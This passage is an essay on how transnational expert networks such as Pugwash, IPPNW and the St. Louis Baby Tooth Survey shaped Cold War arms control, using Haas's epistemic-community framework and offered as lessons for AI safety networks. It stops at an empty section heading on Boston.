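# Transnational expert networks and their influence on technology governance

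## What is a transnational expert network?

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) is a federation of doctors' groups that began with two heart specialists, Bernard Lown of Harvard and Yevgeny Chazov of the Soviet Union's cardiological institute. In December 1980 they and four colleagues, three Americans and three Soviets in all, met in Geneva and agreed to work together against nuclear war. The federation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. By then it had affiliates in 40 countries and represented more than 145,000 health professionals, according to the Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986).

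A transnational expert network is a group of professionals from several countries who work together, outside or alongside their governments, to change policy on a technical matter. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) is one example, and physicists and seismologists formed similar networks during the Cold War. AI safety experts, meaning researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, are forming such networks now, and some look to the nuclear cases for guidance. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website used by many people interested in AI risk, contributors recommend a study of nuclear arms control as evidence that expert communities can sway powerful institutions. One contributor had already drawn on the study for lessons about military AI.

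It is harder to establish how much the Cold War networks influenced anyone, because much of the testimony comes from people who took part. A scientist who met a minister a few months before a policy changed is likely to believe the meeting helped cause the change.

### The nuclear background

From the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it and the United States held nearly all the world's nuclear warheads. Neither could protect its cities from the other's missiles, so each relied on deterrence. Each threatened to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own, and tried to protect enough weapons from a first strike to make the threat believable.

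Many arms control specialists thought that an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, a defence meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, made matters worse. A country that strikes first destroys some of its rival's missiles on the ground, and a good defence might then stop most of the rest. The rival, fearing this, would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence.

Both powers also tested their weapons. At first they tested mostly in the atmosphere, which spread radioactive fallout across borders, but after a 1963 treaty they tested only underground. Distant instruments can detect the tremor from a large underground explosion, but a small one may look like an earthquake. Any ban on underground tests therefore raised the problem of verification, the technical means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

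### Haas's definition

Scholars of international relations usually study expert networks through the concept of an "epistemic community". Haas's introduction to a special issue of *International Organization* (1992) gave the term its standard definition: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in that domain. The members can come from different disciplines, but they share four things.

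Members of a transnational expert network share values, which give them a reason to act. The doctors who founded IPPNW appealed to their professional duty to protect life and preserve health. Members also share causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which actions would help, such as the belief that missile defences drive the other side to build more missiles. They share tests of validity, the criteria by which they weigh evidence. An American and a Soviet seismologist can apply the same criteria to a record of ground motion to decide whether a bomb or an earthquake produced it. Finally, they have what Haas calls a common policy enterprise, which is practical work on a set of problems, done in the belief that it will leave people better off, such as campaigning for a test ban and designing the means to verify it.

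This definition is demanding, and Haas notes that the communities that meet it are fairly small. But members can be economists or engineers as easily as natural scientists, they need not meet formally, and they may all live in one country. Haas is interested in a community's political influence, and he holds that the knowledge it supplies is agreed among its members but not necessarily true. A network could therefore change policy because of a mistaken theory, and a historian who shows that the experts were correct would still need to show that they influenced policy.

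### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's causal sequence starts with leaders who are uncertain what to do, either because the outcome depends heavily on what other states choose or because the consequences of acting can be only partly estimated. Nuclear strategy involved both kinds of uncertainty, and leaders could not turn to experience, the usual remedy, because no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders' expectations about such a war, and about how to control it, came to depend on theories and abstract models developed by an American epistemic community. Leaders do not always notice how little they understand. Haas thinks it often takes a crisis before they seek help, though a scientific finding that reaches the newspapers can have the same effect.

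The experts then interpret the problem. In Haas's account, leaders need them to explain how a physical or social process works and what will probably follow from each course of action, rather than to supply raw data or guess at a rival's intentions. Such an explanation can change what leaders see as the national interest, as well as how they pursue it. A president who believes that more defence brings more safety will want an ABM system. If advisers persuade the same president, who still wants the country to be just as safe, that the system would provoke a larger Soviet missile force, a treaty against such systems starts to look like the national interest.

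The last step is what Haas calls institutionalisation. Members of the community take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, and their views become part of rules, routines and treaties. Those views can then outlast the balance of power that first made them acceptable. Adler's example is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences.

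That example does not fit the word "transnational" well, because Adler's community was based in the United States, as Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Haas's account allows for domestic communities, since an idea can become established in one government, whose officials then carry it to others. But he expects a community with members in several countries to have a stronger and more lasting influence, because it has more channels for spreading its ideas. The ABM treaty supports that expectation only if the scientists' own contacts with Soviet colleagues, and not just American diplomats, helped spread the ideas.

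Haas also notes that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and to have someone to share the blame if it goes wrong. He reports that scholars who start from the theory of organisations expect uncertain leaders to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice. Others, who start from politics, expect leaders to defer only when the advice serves ends they already had or helps them widen their coalition. Both accounts predict that ministers will adopt experts' proposals, so a historian cannot tell from an adoption alone which account is right. Haas adds that experts brought in for show sometimes end up imposing their views.

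### Advocacy networks, lobbies and dialogues

Haas sorts groups by whether their members share values and whether they share beliefs about causes. Members of an epistemic community share both. Members of a profession usually share a way of reasoning about causes but not political aims. For example, some American physicists designed hydrogen bombs, while others campaigned against testing them. Interest groups and social movements have common aims but no agreed causal theory.

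Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the best-known account of one such group, the transnational advocacy network, in a 1998 book. According to Cross, members of an advocacy network rely on values that come from idealism, while members of an epistemic community rely on expert knowledge. *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (Sikkink, 2005) describes what Keck and Sikkink called the boomerang effect, in which activists who are repressed or shut out at home look for allies abroad, including other governments and private groups, to press their government from outside. Technical expertise may help, but the boomerang effect works through pressure, whereas the mechanism Haas describes is persuasion under uncertainty.

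Lobbies also differ from epistemic communities, because their agenda is fixed in advance. To distinguish the two, Haas proposes asking whether a group's members would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs. He argues that an epistemic community would withdraw, while an interest group would carry on. In a case from his special issue that comes close to testing this, atmospheric scientists who worked for a corporation held to their conclusions about the ozone layer even though these ran against the company's immediate economic needs. The test is hard to apply in most other cases because evidence against the group's beliefs has to appear first.

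A Track II dialogue is a format for talks rather than a group with a position. The term covers unofficial policy talks between people from rival countries; when officials also attend, diplomats call them Track 1.5. The Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957 onwards, are the standard nuclear example. People can attend such talks for years without agreeing on anything, and an epistemic community can use them as one channel among several. Haas cites research by the sociologist Diana Crane on international scientific associations, which found that members' shared causal beliefs did more to determine outcomes than the organisations they worked through. If that holds for arms control, the number of meetings is a poor measure of influence.

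Real networks mix these types. IPPNW, for example, drew its authority from a profession. Its founders agreed to circulate the same factual information about nuclear war in East and West, as experts would. They also agreed to a careful form of advocacy, in which the organisation might promote steps to prevent such a war but would take no position on any government's specific policies. With 145,000 members, it was far too large for everyone to share a detailed causal theory.

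Cross holds that an epistemic community's policy goals must derive from its expert knowledge, or it loses authority with the officials it wants to persuade. Doctors can use medical knowledge to show what blast, burns and radiation do to people and how few of the injured a hospital could treat, but not whether a freeze on new nuclear weapons would make war less likely than a build-up would. A doctor who recommends the freeze is therefore making a political judgement, which an official may ignore while accepting the medical evidence.

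Scholars also disagree on the labels. Hall et al., in *International Studies Review*, cite a 1999 study by Matthew Evangelista as showing the power of activist networks to overturn the logic of the Cold War, though Evangelista's activists were largely scientists and physicians. A network's type therefore matters less for judging its influence than what it did and at which point its efforts took effect or stalled.

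### Four steps to a changed policy

For a network to change policy through its expertise, four things must happen. The experts must agree among themselves, translate the technical risk into terms that officials or the public can understand and act on, and reach the people who decide. The decision must then differ from what it would have been without them. The order can vary, since a government sometimes convenes the experts before they agree on anything, but a claim of influence is incomplete unless it covers all four, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

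Agreement among members is the easiest to document. Haas recommends identifying members from delegation lists and the names on background reports, then reading their early publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures to learn what they believed. In fields that use mathematical models, researchers can also check whether members' equations contain the same key variables. A joint communiqué is weaker evidence because careful wording can hide disagreement. Such disagreement matters because, Haas observes, when experts split into factions, issues have tended to be settled more on political merits than on technical ones.

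Translation can be seen in public statements. In 1981 Lown called the prevention of nuclear war "a new province of preventative medicine", a phrase IPPNW still quotes in its own history. It moves a question of strategy into a field where doctors have standing and most people have some experience. The phrase shows that the doctors had restated the danger, but not that the restatement worked. Showing that requires officials or members of the public who began to use the new terms, figures or comparisons only after hearing them. Cross gives an example from trade policy. Governments did not speak of services as part of trade until a group of experts on services began to make its case; later they included services in the world trade talks held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Such a shift in vocabulary can be dated, and it is better evidence than audience figures or the number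 of pamphlets printed.

Showing that a network had access requires records from the people it tried to influence, such as appointment diaries, memoranda sent to a leader, or evidence of a seat on an advisory committee. Sikkink summarises the political scientist Thomas Risse as arguing that transnational actors must gain access to the political system of the state they hope to influence and then contribute to a winning coalition there. Access meets only the first of these conditions. A leader may receive a famous scientist out of courtesy, for publicity, or to add prestige to a policy already settled.

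Most claims of influence run into trouble at the decision itself. They have to show counterfactual influence, the difference the network made compared with what would have happened without it, and a policy change after the experts spoke is not enough to show that. Haas's method is to trace the experts' effect on decision-makers at particular moments, identify credible alternatives that their influence closed off, and work through the other possible explanations. In the nuclear cases, those include the cost of the weapons, military advice, an approaching election and a new leader with different ideas. He also asks for comparisons between countries where the network was active and countries where it was not, and between the periods before, during and after its work. Minutes that record a leader's reasons are better evidence than an adviser's account of them in a memoir thirty years later.

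This is harder than usual for the Cold War because there were only two superpowers, which leaves historians very few cases to compare. Some of what experts achieve may also leave hardly any record, such as a weapon that nobody built or a proposal that an adviser blocked in committee. Taken too far, though, this second point would let any network claim credit for everything that did not happen. Haas, who had good reason to think well of expert influence, conceded that studies of scientists' effects on American policy and regulation had found them slight and temporary at best.

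## Did scientists' private meetings lead to arms treaties?

Historians who rate scientists' influence highly often point to the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Several say the conferences contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

The conferences grew out of an accident. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, code-named Castle Bravo, produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout showered a Japanese fishing boat in waters that were supposed to be safe. The crew fell ill with radiation sickness, and one man died. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the press covered the accident around the world and scientists began to challenge official claims that fallout posed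 little danger to health.

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. Albert Einstein was among its eleven signatories, nine of whom had won Nobel Prizes. They warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and they called on scientists to meet to discuss the danger. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, offered to host the meeting in December 1956, but the organisers cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, according to *Editor's Pick* in the Indian magazine The Caravan. Russell then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, who paid for a meeting on his estate in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

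Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union, attended the first Pugwash conference in July 1957. They hoped to influence governments, give scientists a channel of communication and educate the public. A small Continuing Committee, chaired by Russell, chose the place, topics and guests for each later conference. Attendance reached 175 at the 1962 London conference. By 1967, some 430 scientists had attended at least once, according to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020).

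### Why the meetings were private

The committee invited scientists as individuals and asked them not to speak for their governments. They met in private for three to five days and then published a statement of their main findings and recommendations. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in later exchanges of this kind, gives the best reason for this arrangement in *Arms Control Physics* (1989). He observes that government agencies are reluctant to explore new ideas because doing so may reduce their room for political manoeuvre. The scientists could not commit anyone to anything, so they were free to try out an idea while officials waited to see whether it was any good. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash from London, described it in 1967 as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

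The organisers also had to protect the conferences' reputation. In the West, "peace" had come to sound like a Soviet slogan, and critics in the United States called Pugwash a communist front. The committee broke with Eaton after two years because the American public saw his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet. Senior British and American members tried to bring in scientists from both the left and the right, including some with ties to the political establishment. Those ties made the group look more respectable and gave it a route into government.

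Many of the relevant records are still classified, and Kraft and colleagues think the meetings' informality makes it hard to assess what they achieved. They conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly.

### How far Moscow directed its scientists

Under the rules, scientists were meant to attend the Pugwash conferences as private individuals, but Soviet scientists could not. The Communist Party and the governing body of the Soviet Academy of Sciences supervised them, and the state decided who could travel. In the early years the government hoped to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. When Pugwash met in Moscow in 1960, the Soviet delegation argued for general and complete disarmament and an end to nuclear tests, as the party's guidelines required. Matthew Evangelista, the Cornell political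 scientist who wrote the fullest study of the Soviet side, *Unarmed Forces* (1999), reports that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent.

The Soviet delegates still had some freedom. The historian Fabian Lüscher argues in *Party, Peers, Publicity* that they were balancing overlapping loyalties. They could lose their place if they openly contradicted the government, but they would lose the trust of their Western colleagues if they only repeated official positions. Control had loosened by the mid-1960s, and at a 1967 conference a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official argued against them.

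American participants had government connections too. In his introduction to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista notes that some of them kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show their Soviet counterparts that they were worth talking to. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the government's arms control agency from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

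These links to the state made Pugwash less independent, but they also made it a more useful channel to the Soviet government. Moscow monitored its delegates, so what American scientists said at the meetings had a good chance of reaching Soviet officials.

### The 1963 treaty and the problem of underground tests

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how seven months of hurried tests followed before the three countries began a moratorium. Turning the moratorium into a treaty depended on whether each side could catch the other cheating.

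Seismic instruments inside a country make it easier to detect a small underground explosion and to tell it from an earthquake. If the records are inconclusive, inspectors can visit the site and look for signs of a test.

In the summer of 1958 the three governments sent teams of scientists to Geneva to work out how to police a ban. These were official talks, separate from Pugwash, and von Hippel calls them the first technical cooperation between American and Soviet scientists in support of arms control. The teams agreed on a network of seismic stations, some inside the nuclear powers' territory, and on inspections at the sites of suspicious tremors.

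The agreement came under strain within months. When diplomats opened negotiations at the end of October, the American delegation immediately produced new evidence that the network might need more stations. It also asked whether a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavern, where the blast would shake the surrounding rock less. American opponents of a ban said this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would register like a one-kiloton one. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* calls this claim exaggerated. Soviet negotiators found it hard to believe that the Americans would change their position on something so important purely because of scientific findings.

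By 1959 the experts themselves disagreed about the seismic data, the theories and even the instruments, according to a Physics Today article on the early talks. This is hard to reconcile with Haas's idea that shared tests of validity hold an expert community together. Seismologists from the two countries had much the same training, but once a treaty depended on their answers, they no longer agreed on what the evidence showed.

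The talks broke down in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane. They resumed under President Kennedy, but the moratorium collapsed in 1961 and both sides began testing again.

At the London Pugwash conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed narrowing their countries' dispute over inspections by placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each country. No foreign staff would live at the stations, which would ease Soviet fears of spying, and the seals would show whether anyone had tampered with the instruments. Better records would leave fewer unexplained tremors, so fewer inspections would be needed. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. American negotiators had asked for eight to ten inspections and later came down to seven, but the two sides never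 agreed on a number.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a limited test ban treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations without placing equipment or inspectors on the other's territory. Underground tests remained legal because the two governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them.

The sealed stations are good evidence of access, since they were proposed at a private meeting and appeared in a Soviet leader's offer three months later. But they were designed for the part of the ban that the negotiators dropped, and the final treaty did not include them. Those who credit Pugwash with the treaty rely on more general testimony. The historian Paul Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) cites people closely involved in negotiating both treaties who gave Pugwash direct credit,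 according to a summary by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Negotiators had no obvious reason to give away credit, so their testimony carries some weight, but it does not show that the treaty would have failed without the conferences.

Pugwash may have contributed more through its work on fallout. Scientists at its meetings shared data on radiation when little was known about its effects, and Kraft and colleagues think these exchanges improved understanding of the danger. Fear of fallout had turned many politicians and members of the public against testing. By dealing with the fallout, the treaty also removed much of the public pressure to ban the remaining tests. Von Hippel suggests this is one reason the public responded so weakly when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests in 1985.

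### The case against missile defence

The ABM Treaty is a better test of the scientists' influence because the argument against missile defence can be traced from one group of people to the next. Scholars call this the strategic-stability argument, and it began among American scientists and strategists.

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 missiles, each with one warhead. A surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's missiles, leaving 200 to retaliate with. Each government believes that no victory would be worth having 200 warheads land on its cities, so neither attacks. Country A now builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads.

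| What B fires at A | Warheads that reach A without a defence | Warheads that reach A with a defence |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 missiles, because B strikes first | 1,000 | 850 |
| The 200 missiles left after A strikes first | 200 | 50 |

The defence does little against a full attack, but it stops three-quarters of a weakened counterattack. It is therefore most useful to a country that has already struck first. In a crisis, B may fire its missiles before it loses them, and A, expecting this, has a reason to fire even sooner.

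In the same example, a defence could speed up the arms race. If A can stop 150 warheads, B needs 350 missiles to survive a surprise attack for 200 warheads to get through. If the attack still destroys four-fifths of B's missiles, B must start with 1,750. The defence has therefore given B a reason to build 750 more missiles, and A may then want more too.

The argument depends on B being able to build missiles more cheaply than A can build interceptors, and on B planning for the worst case. A critic can challenge both assumptions. A country that hides many of its missiles in submarines would lose fewer in a surprise attack, and so would have less reason to respond to A's interceptors. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, rejects the wider claim that American weapons programmes drove Soviet ones and traces the dispute through several episodes, including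 the decision to forgo missile defences.

Many American officers found the theory odd at first. It implied that if a vulnerable Soviet force might fire in haste, the United States should avoid threatening that force. The United States should then perhaps leave its own cities undefended, even if it one day learned how to defend them.

### From American to Soviet scientists

The evidence that the argument began in America is strong, because the people who made it published books, wrote reports and testified before Congress. In 1957 Jerome Wiesner, later Kennedy's science adviser, was staff director of a government study of defence. He concluded from it that the United States could not protect its people in a nuclear war, however much it spent. Scientists like Wiesner worked alongside economists and strategists such as Thomas Schelling. Adler's study of this community, *The emergence of cooperation*,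 describes it as several factions with enough common ground to work against shared rivals. An enlarged edition of a 1960 journal issue on arms control sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence under Kennedy and Johnson, came to speak of an "action-reaction phenomenon" in the arms race.

Pugwash gave American scientists an opportunity to put the argument against missile defence to Soviet scientists, though the argument did not originate there. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. According to von Hippel, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that year that the defences would not work against a determined opponent and that deploying them would set off a race between defence and offence. Both claims can be true, because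 a government that cannot be sure its rival's defences will fail may still build more missiles to be safe.

In January 1964 the head of the Soviet scientists' delegation was deeply sceptical, but later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who saw him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. Evangelista, who has worked in the Moscow archives of the Academy of Sciences, the party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, also finds that the Soviet participants did not initially accept the logic of mutual deterrence, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them.

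The evidence is good for that one man, though some of it comes from the people who were trying to persuade him. It is weaker for the rest of the delegation, because few Soviet scientists recorded what they thought. The public disagreement in 1967 shows that at least one other senior scientist held the new view by then.

Soviet scientists could have come across the argument without Pugwash. Some Soviet citizens turned against missile defence after thinking about it themselves or reading American writers, though Evangelista describes them as unusually independent-minded. American articles also discussed the question mostly in terms of American interests. In person, an American physicist could explain why a treaty would serve the Soviet Union, answer objections, and return to the subject a few months later with someone who had learned to trust him. The meetings therefore probably changed minds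 that reading alone would not have.

*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig, 1996) finds that scientists needed smaller and more efficient forms of cooperation than the large Pugwash conferences to have a political effect. The most important was a joint American-Soviet study group on disarmament, which participants first suggested at the Moscow conference of 1960. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side until the project ended in 1975. Pugwash still deserves some credit for the group, because American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way of meeting to discuss security when the conferences began.

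### From Soviet scientists to Soviet leaders

The decision lay with a small circle of Soviet leaders, chiefly the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, the premier Alexei Kosygin, and a commission on arms control. Some Soviet participants in Pugwash could reach these men. Von Hippel writes that two of the participants "helped bring their government around": Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet nuclear fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. Both had senior colleagues whom the leaders respected.

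The evidence that they used this access to argue against missile defence is weak. Von Hippel's account is confident, but his only source for it is a footnote by R. L. Garthoff in a 1984 book on missile defence, according to the reference list in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics*. Evangelista found very little record of scientists appealing directly to leaders. One of the most valuable documents he found is Millionshchikov's September 1972 report on the first fifteen years of Soviet participation in Pugwash. It needs careful reading, because Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, to persuade the government to keep supporting the group.

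Other evidence shows that officials were paying attention. Soviet government representatives attended a meeting of the joint study group in December 1967, and the leaders learned of the disagreement at that year's Pugwash conference. Soviet policy-making was so secret that the lack of written appeals does not show that nobody made any. But without such records, the case for influence rests largely on who knew whom and the order of events.

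The timing does not entirely support the claim that the scientists' meetings led to a treaty. In November 1964, the year the head of the delegation changed his mind, the Soviet army paraded what appeared to be a new anti-missile system, called Galosh, through Moscow. When President Johnson and McNamara urged Kosygin to limit missile defences at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, he rejected the idea, so if the scientists had been making their case to him since 1964, they had not yet persuaded him.

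Soviet officials later adopted the argument. In a November 1971 article in an academic journal, a Soviet military writer set out the strategic reasons for limiting missile defence, and the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, later made the same point. Changes in vocabulary can be good evidence of influence, but here they are ambiguous because the Soviet Union was by then negotiating with the Americans, and using American terms was a convenient way to show it wanted a deal.

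### What else could explain the treaty?

The Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. Their own projects had gone badly, so they may have given up on the technology. If they expected the defences to fail, they would lose almost nothing by limiting them and would gain a diplomatic success.

Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, partly to improve relations with the United States. *The emergence of cooperation* gives further motives: the leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal recognition that the two countries were equals, and hoped to move money to the civilian economy. These motives explain why they wanted a treaty better than why it limited missile defence, since a leader who believed that missile defence worked would have had reason to trade away something else.

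American officials may also have persuaded Soviet leaders, since they made the same case against missile defense directly, before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. Soviet leaders would have heard it even if no scientist had mentioned it. However, they may have found their own scientists more believable, because they had good reason to suspect an American negotiator who advised them not to defend Moscow.

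Soviet strategy was also changing. During the 1960s the armed forces moved away from planning to strike first when an attack seemed close, and towards keeping enough missiles safe to retaliate. The argument against missile defence makes much more sense to a government that plans to retaliate. Scientists may have contributed to the change, and the president of the Academy of Sciences once argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive weapons. But much of the pressure came from the military, so it is hard to separate the scientists' influence from that of the wider shift in strategy.

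Evangelista finds none of the competing explanations sufficient. He thinks Soviet leaders needed a strategic reason to give up missile defence, because some officials were still optimistic about it, and that the scientists supplied that reason. Alternatively, every technical adviser may have already lost faith in the defences, in which case the leaders would have signed a treaty regardless of what the scientists said about stability. The surviving evidence makes these accounts about equally likely.

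Kubbig claims that Pugwash and the joint study group made a major contribution to changing Moscow's position. An even chance that the scientists made the difference is a weaker claim, but it is still more than most expert networks could show. The second account also leaves room for the scientists' influence. American physicists had been telling their Soviet colleagues since 1964 that the defences would not work, and this may have added to the advisers' pessimism, though the failure of the Soviet Union's own projects probably mattered more.

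None of this explains why the United States signed the treaty. American scientists opposed missile defence openly. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported it, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence were against it. Their campaign helped make the system controversial in Congress, but President Nixon had his own aims. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that his administration negotiated the treaty to reduce weapons, make war less likely and gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. The scientists' theory was therefore only part of the reason for the agreement, even for the United States.

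### What the treaty did

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972, together with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The treaty allowed each country two missile-defense sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, but barred it from defending its whole territory. In 1974 they reduced the limit to one site each. Official negotiators settled these details, and there is no sign that either government used the Pugwash conferences to exchange information about its plans.

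The treaty and the agreement signed with it made later negotiations easier, because both governments had accepted, at least in public, that missile defences could be dangerous. Their direct effect on the arms race was probably small. Neither country had a workable plan for stopping a full-scale attack in 1972, so the treaty prevented little that was about to happen. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly afterwards, although the simple version of the stability argument implies that limiting defences should have slowed its growth.

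The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, so that it could build a national missile defence.

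## How did doctors and climate scientists explain nuclear war?

The physicists who argued against missile defence mostly addressed people who already thought about nuclear strategy. Other experts tried to reach voters and legislators by describing dangers that were easier to picture. Scientists in St. Louis measured radioactive fallout in children's teeth. Doctors in Boston worked out what a nuclear attack would do to their city and its hospitals, and climate scientists later calculated how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the planet.

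### Fallout in children's teeth

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that loses half its radioactivity in about 28 years. Tests in the atmosphere carried it into the stratosphere, and rain and snow brought it back down. Strontium behaves much like calcium, so plants absorbed it from the soil, cows passed it into their milk, and it collected in children's bones and teeth.

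In the early 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission secretly studied the strontium from nuclear fallout that was building up in people. According to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021), its Project Sunshine gathered more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed an open alternative in *Nature*, in which health agencies would collect the milk teeth that children shed naturally. The crown of a tooth keeps the strontium it took in while forming, so each tooth records the strontium that mother and child swallowed around the time of the birth.

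That December a new group in St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, took up the idea. Its founders were doctors, university scientists, clergy and civic campaigners, and about half were women. *Baby Tooth Survey*, the committee's booklet from about 1960, describes how volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores, while children's television programmes appealed for teeth. Each donor received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The volunteers collected 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960 and about 300,000 by 1970, when the survey ended.

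Washington University's dental school measured the strontium, with a five-year federal grant of $197,454. Single teeth were hard to test accurately, so the staff pooled them after sorting them by type, place, date of birth, and whether the baby was bottle-fed or breastfed, because these affect how much strontium a tooth absorbs. The chemist Harold Rosenthal then measured the strontium-90 per gram of calcium in each batch.

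Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, gives a simple rule that links teeth to milk:

strontium-90 in the tooth = K × strontium-90 in the milk

K depends on the tooth. It is 0.63 for a bottle-fed child's front teeth, which form about one-third before birth, and 0.77 for second molars, which form almost entirely after birth. If the milk contained 10 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium, the front teeth would contain about 6.3. Because milk measurements were easy to obtain, the rule gave the survey an independent check.

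Louise Reiss, the physician who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science* in late 1961. *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) drew on 20,439 teeth. Front teeth from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, and the figure for children born three years later was 0.588. Later papers reported much larger increases.

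| Years of birth compared | Increase in strontium-90 | Year of publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 and 1954 | about 3 times | 1961 |
| 1951 and 1957 | 7 times | 1963 |
| 1950 and 1963 | 20 to 80 times | 1969 |

The size of the increase in strontium-90 depends heavily on the starting year, because children born before 1950 had almost none in their teeth. Rosenthal's highest average for front teeth, 10.6 picocuries in children born around the end of 1963, is about 56 times Reiss's figure for 1951. But children start to lose their front teeth at about six, so nobody could have measured that peak in shed teeth until long after the test ban treaty of 1963. The Missouri Encyclopedia reports that the survey announced a thirty-fold rise in 1963, which is hard to reconcile with the sevenfold rise in Rosenthal's paper of the same year.

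The survey measured children's exposure to strontium-90 and could not be used to predict how many would fall ill. Rosenthal wrote that the biological effects were unknown. In 2011 Mangano's research group reported that 20 tooth donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50 had more than twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as 40 healthy donors. The sample was very small, and by 2021 nobody had tried to replicate the result.

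### Did the teeth help to end atmospheric tests?

Many accounts give the survey a large role in bringing about the treaty. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* lists the survey's early results among the things that helped persuade President Kennedy to negotiate, but cites no record of this. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the survey and local activism probably contributed to President Eisenhower's earlier pause in testing. The survey could not have contributed, because the pause began in the autumn of 1958, before the volunteers had collected any teeth.

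There is better evidence that Kennedy worried about fallout in general. Alvarez and Mangano report that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, discussed the tooth results with him. They also quote a story from a 1965 book by Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide and biographer. When Kennedy heard that rain brings fallout to earth, he asked whether it was in the rain outside at that moment, then looked out of the window and did not speak for several minutes. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) quotes his public warning about children "with cancer in their bones". Neither the story nor the warning mentions teeth, and Kennedy had many other sources of information about fallout.

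The survey was used more directly in the debate in August 1963, when Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, urged the Senate to approve the treaty and cited the build-up of fallout in people. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped found the committee, later said that letters from parents had persuaded the senators. He thought the parents' knowledge mattered more than their fear, because they "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'" and could explain why it was dangerous.

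If Commoner was right, members of the public were using a technical term that few of them would have known ten years earlier, which is strong evidence that the survey's explanation worked. But Commoner was one of the campaign's organisers, and newspapers had been covering fallout since 1954. The governments had already agreed the treaty when Eric Reiss testified, so any effect on the Senate could only have been on ratification. Senators approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and 15 of them would have had to change sides to defeat it. The survey probably made the treaty more popular, but it is unlikely to have decided whether there was one.

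### Boston after an attack

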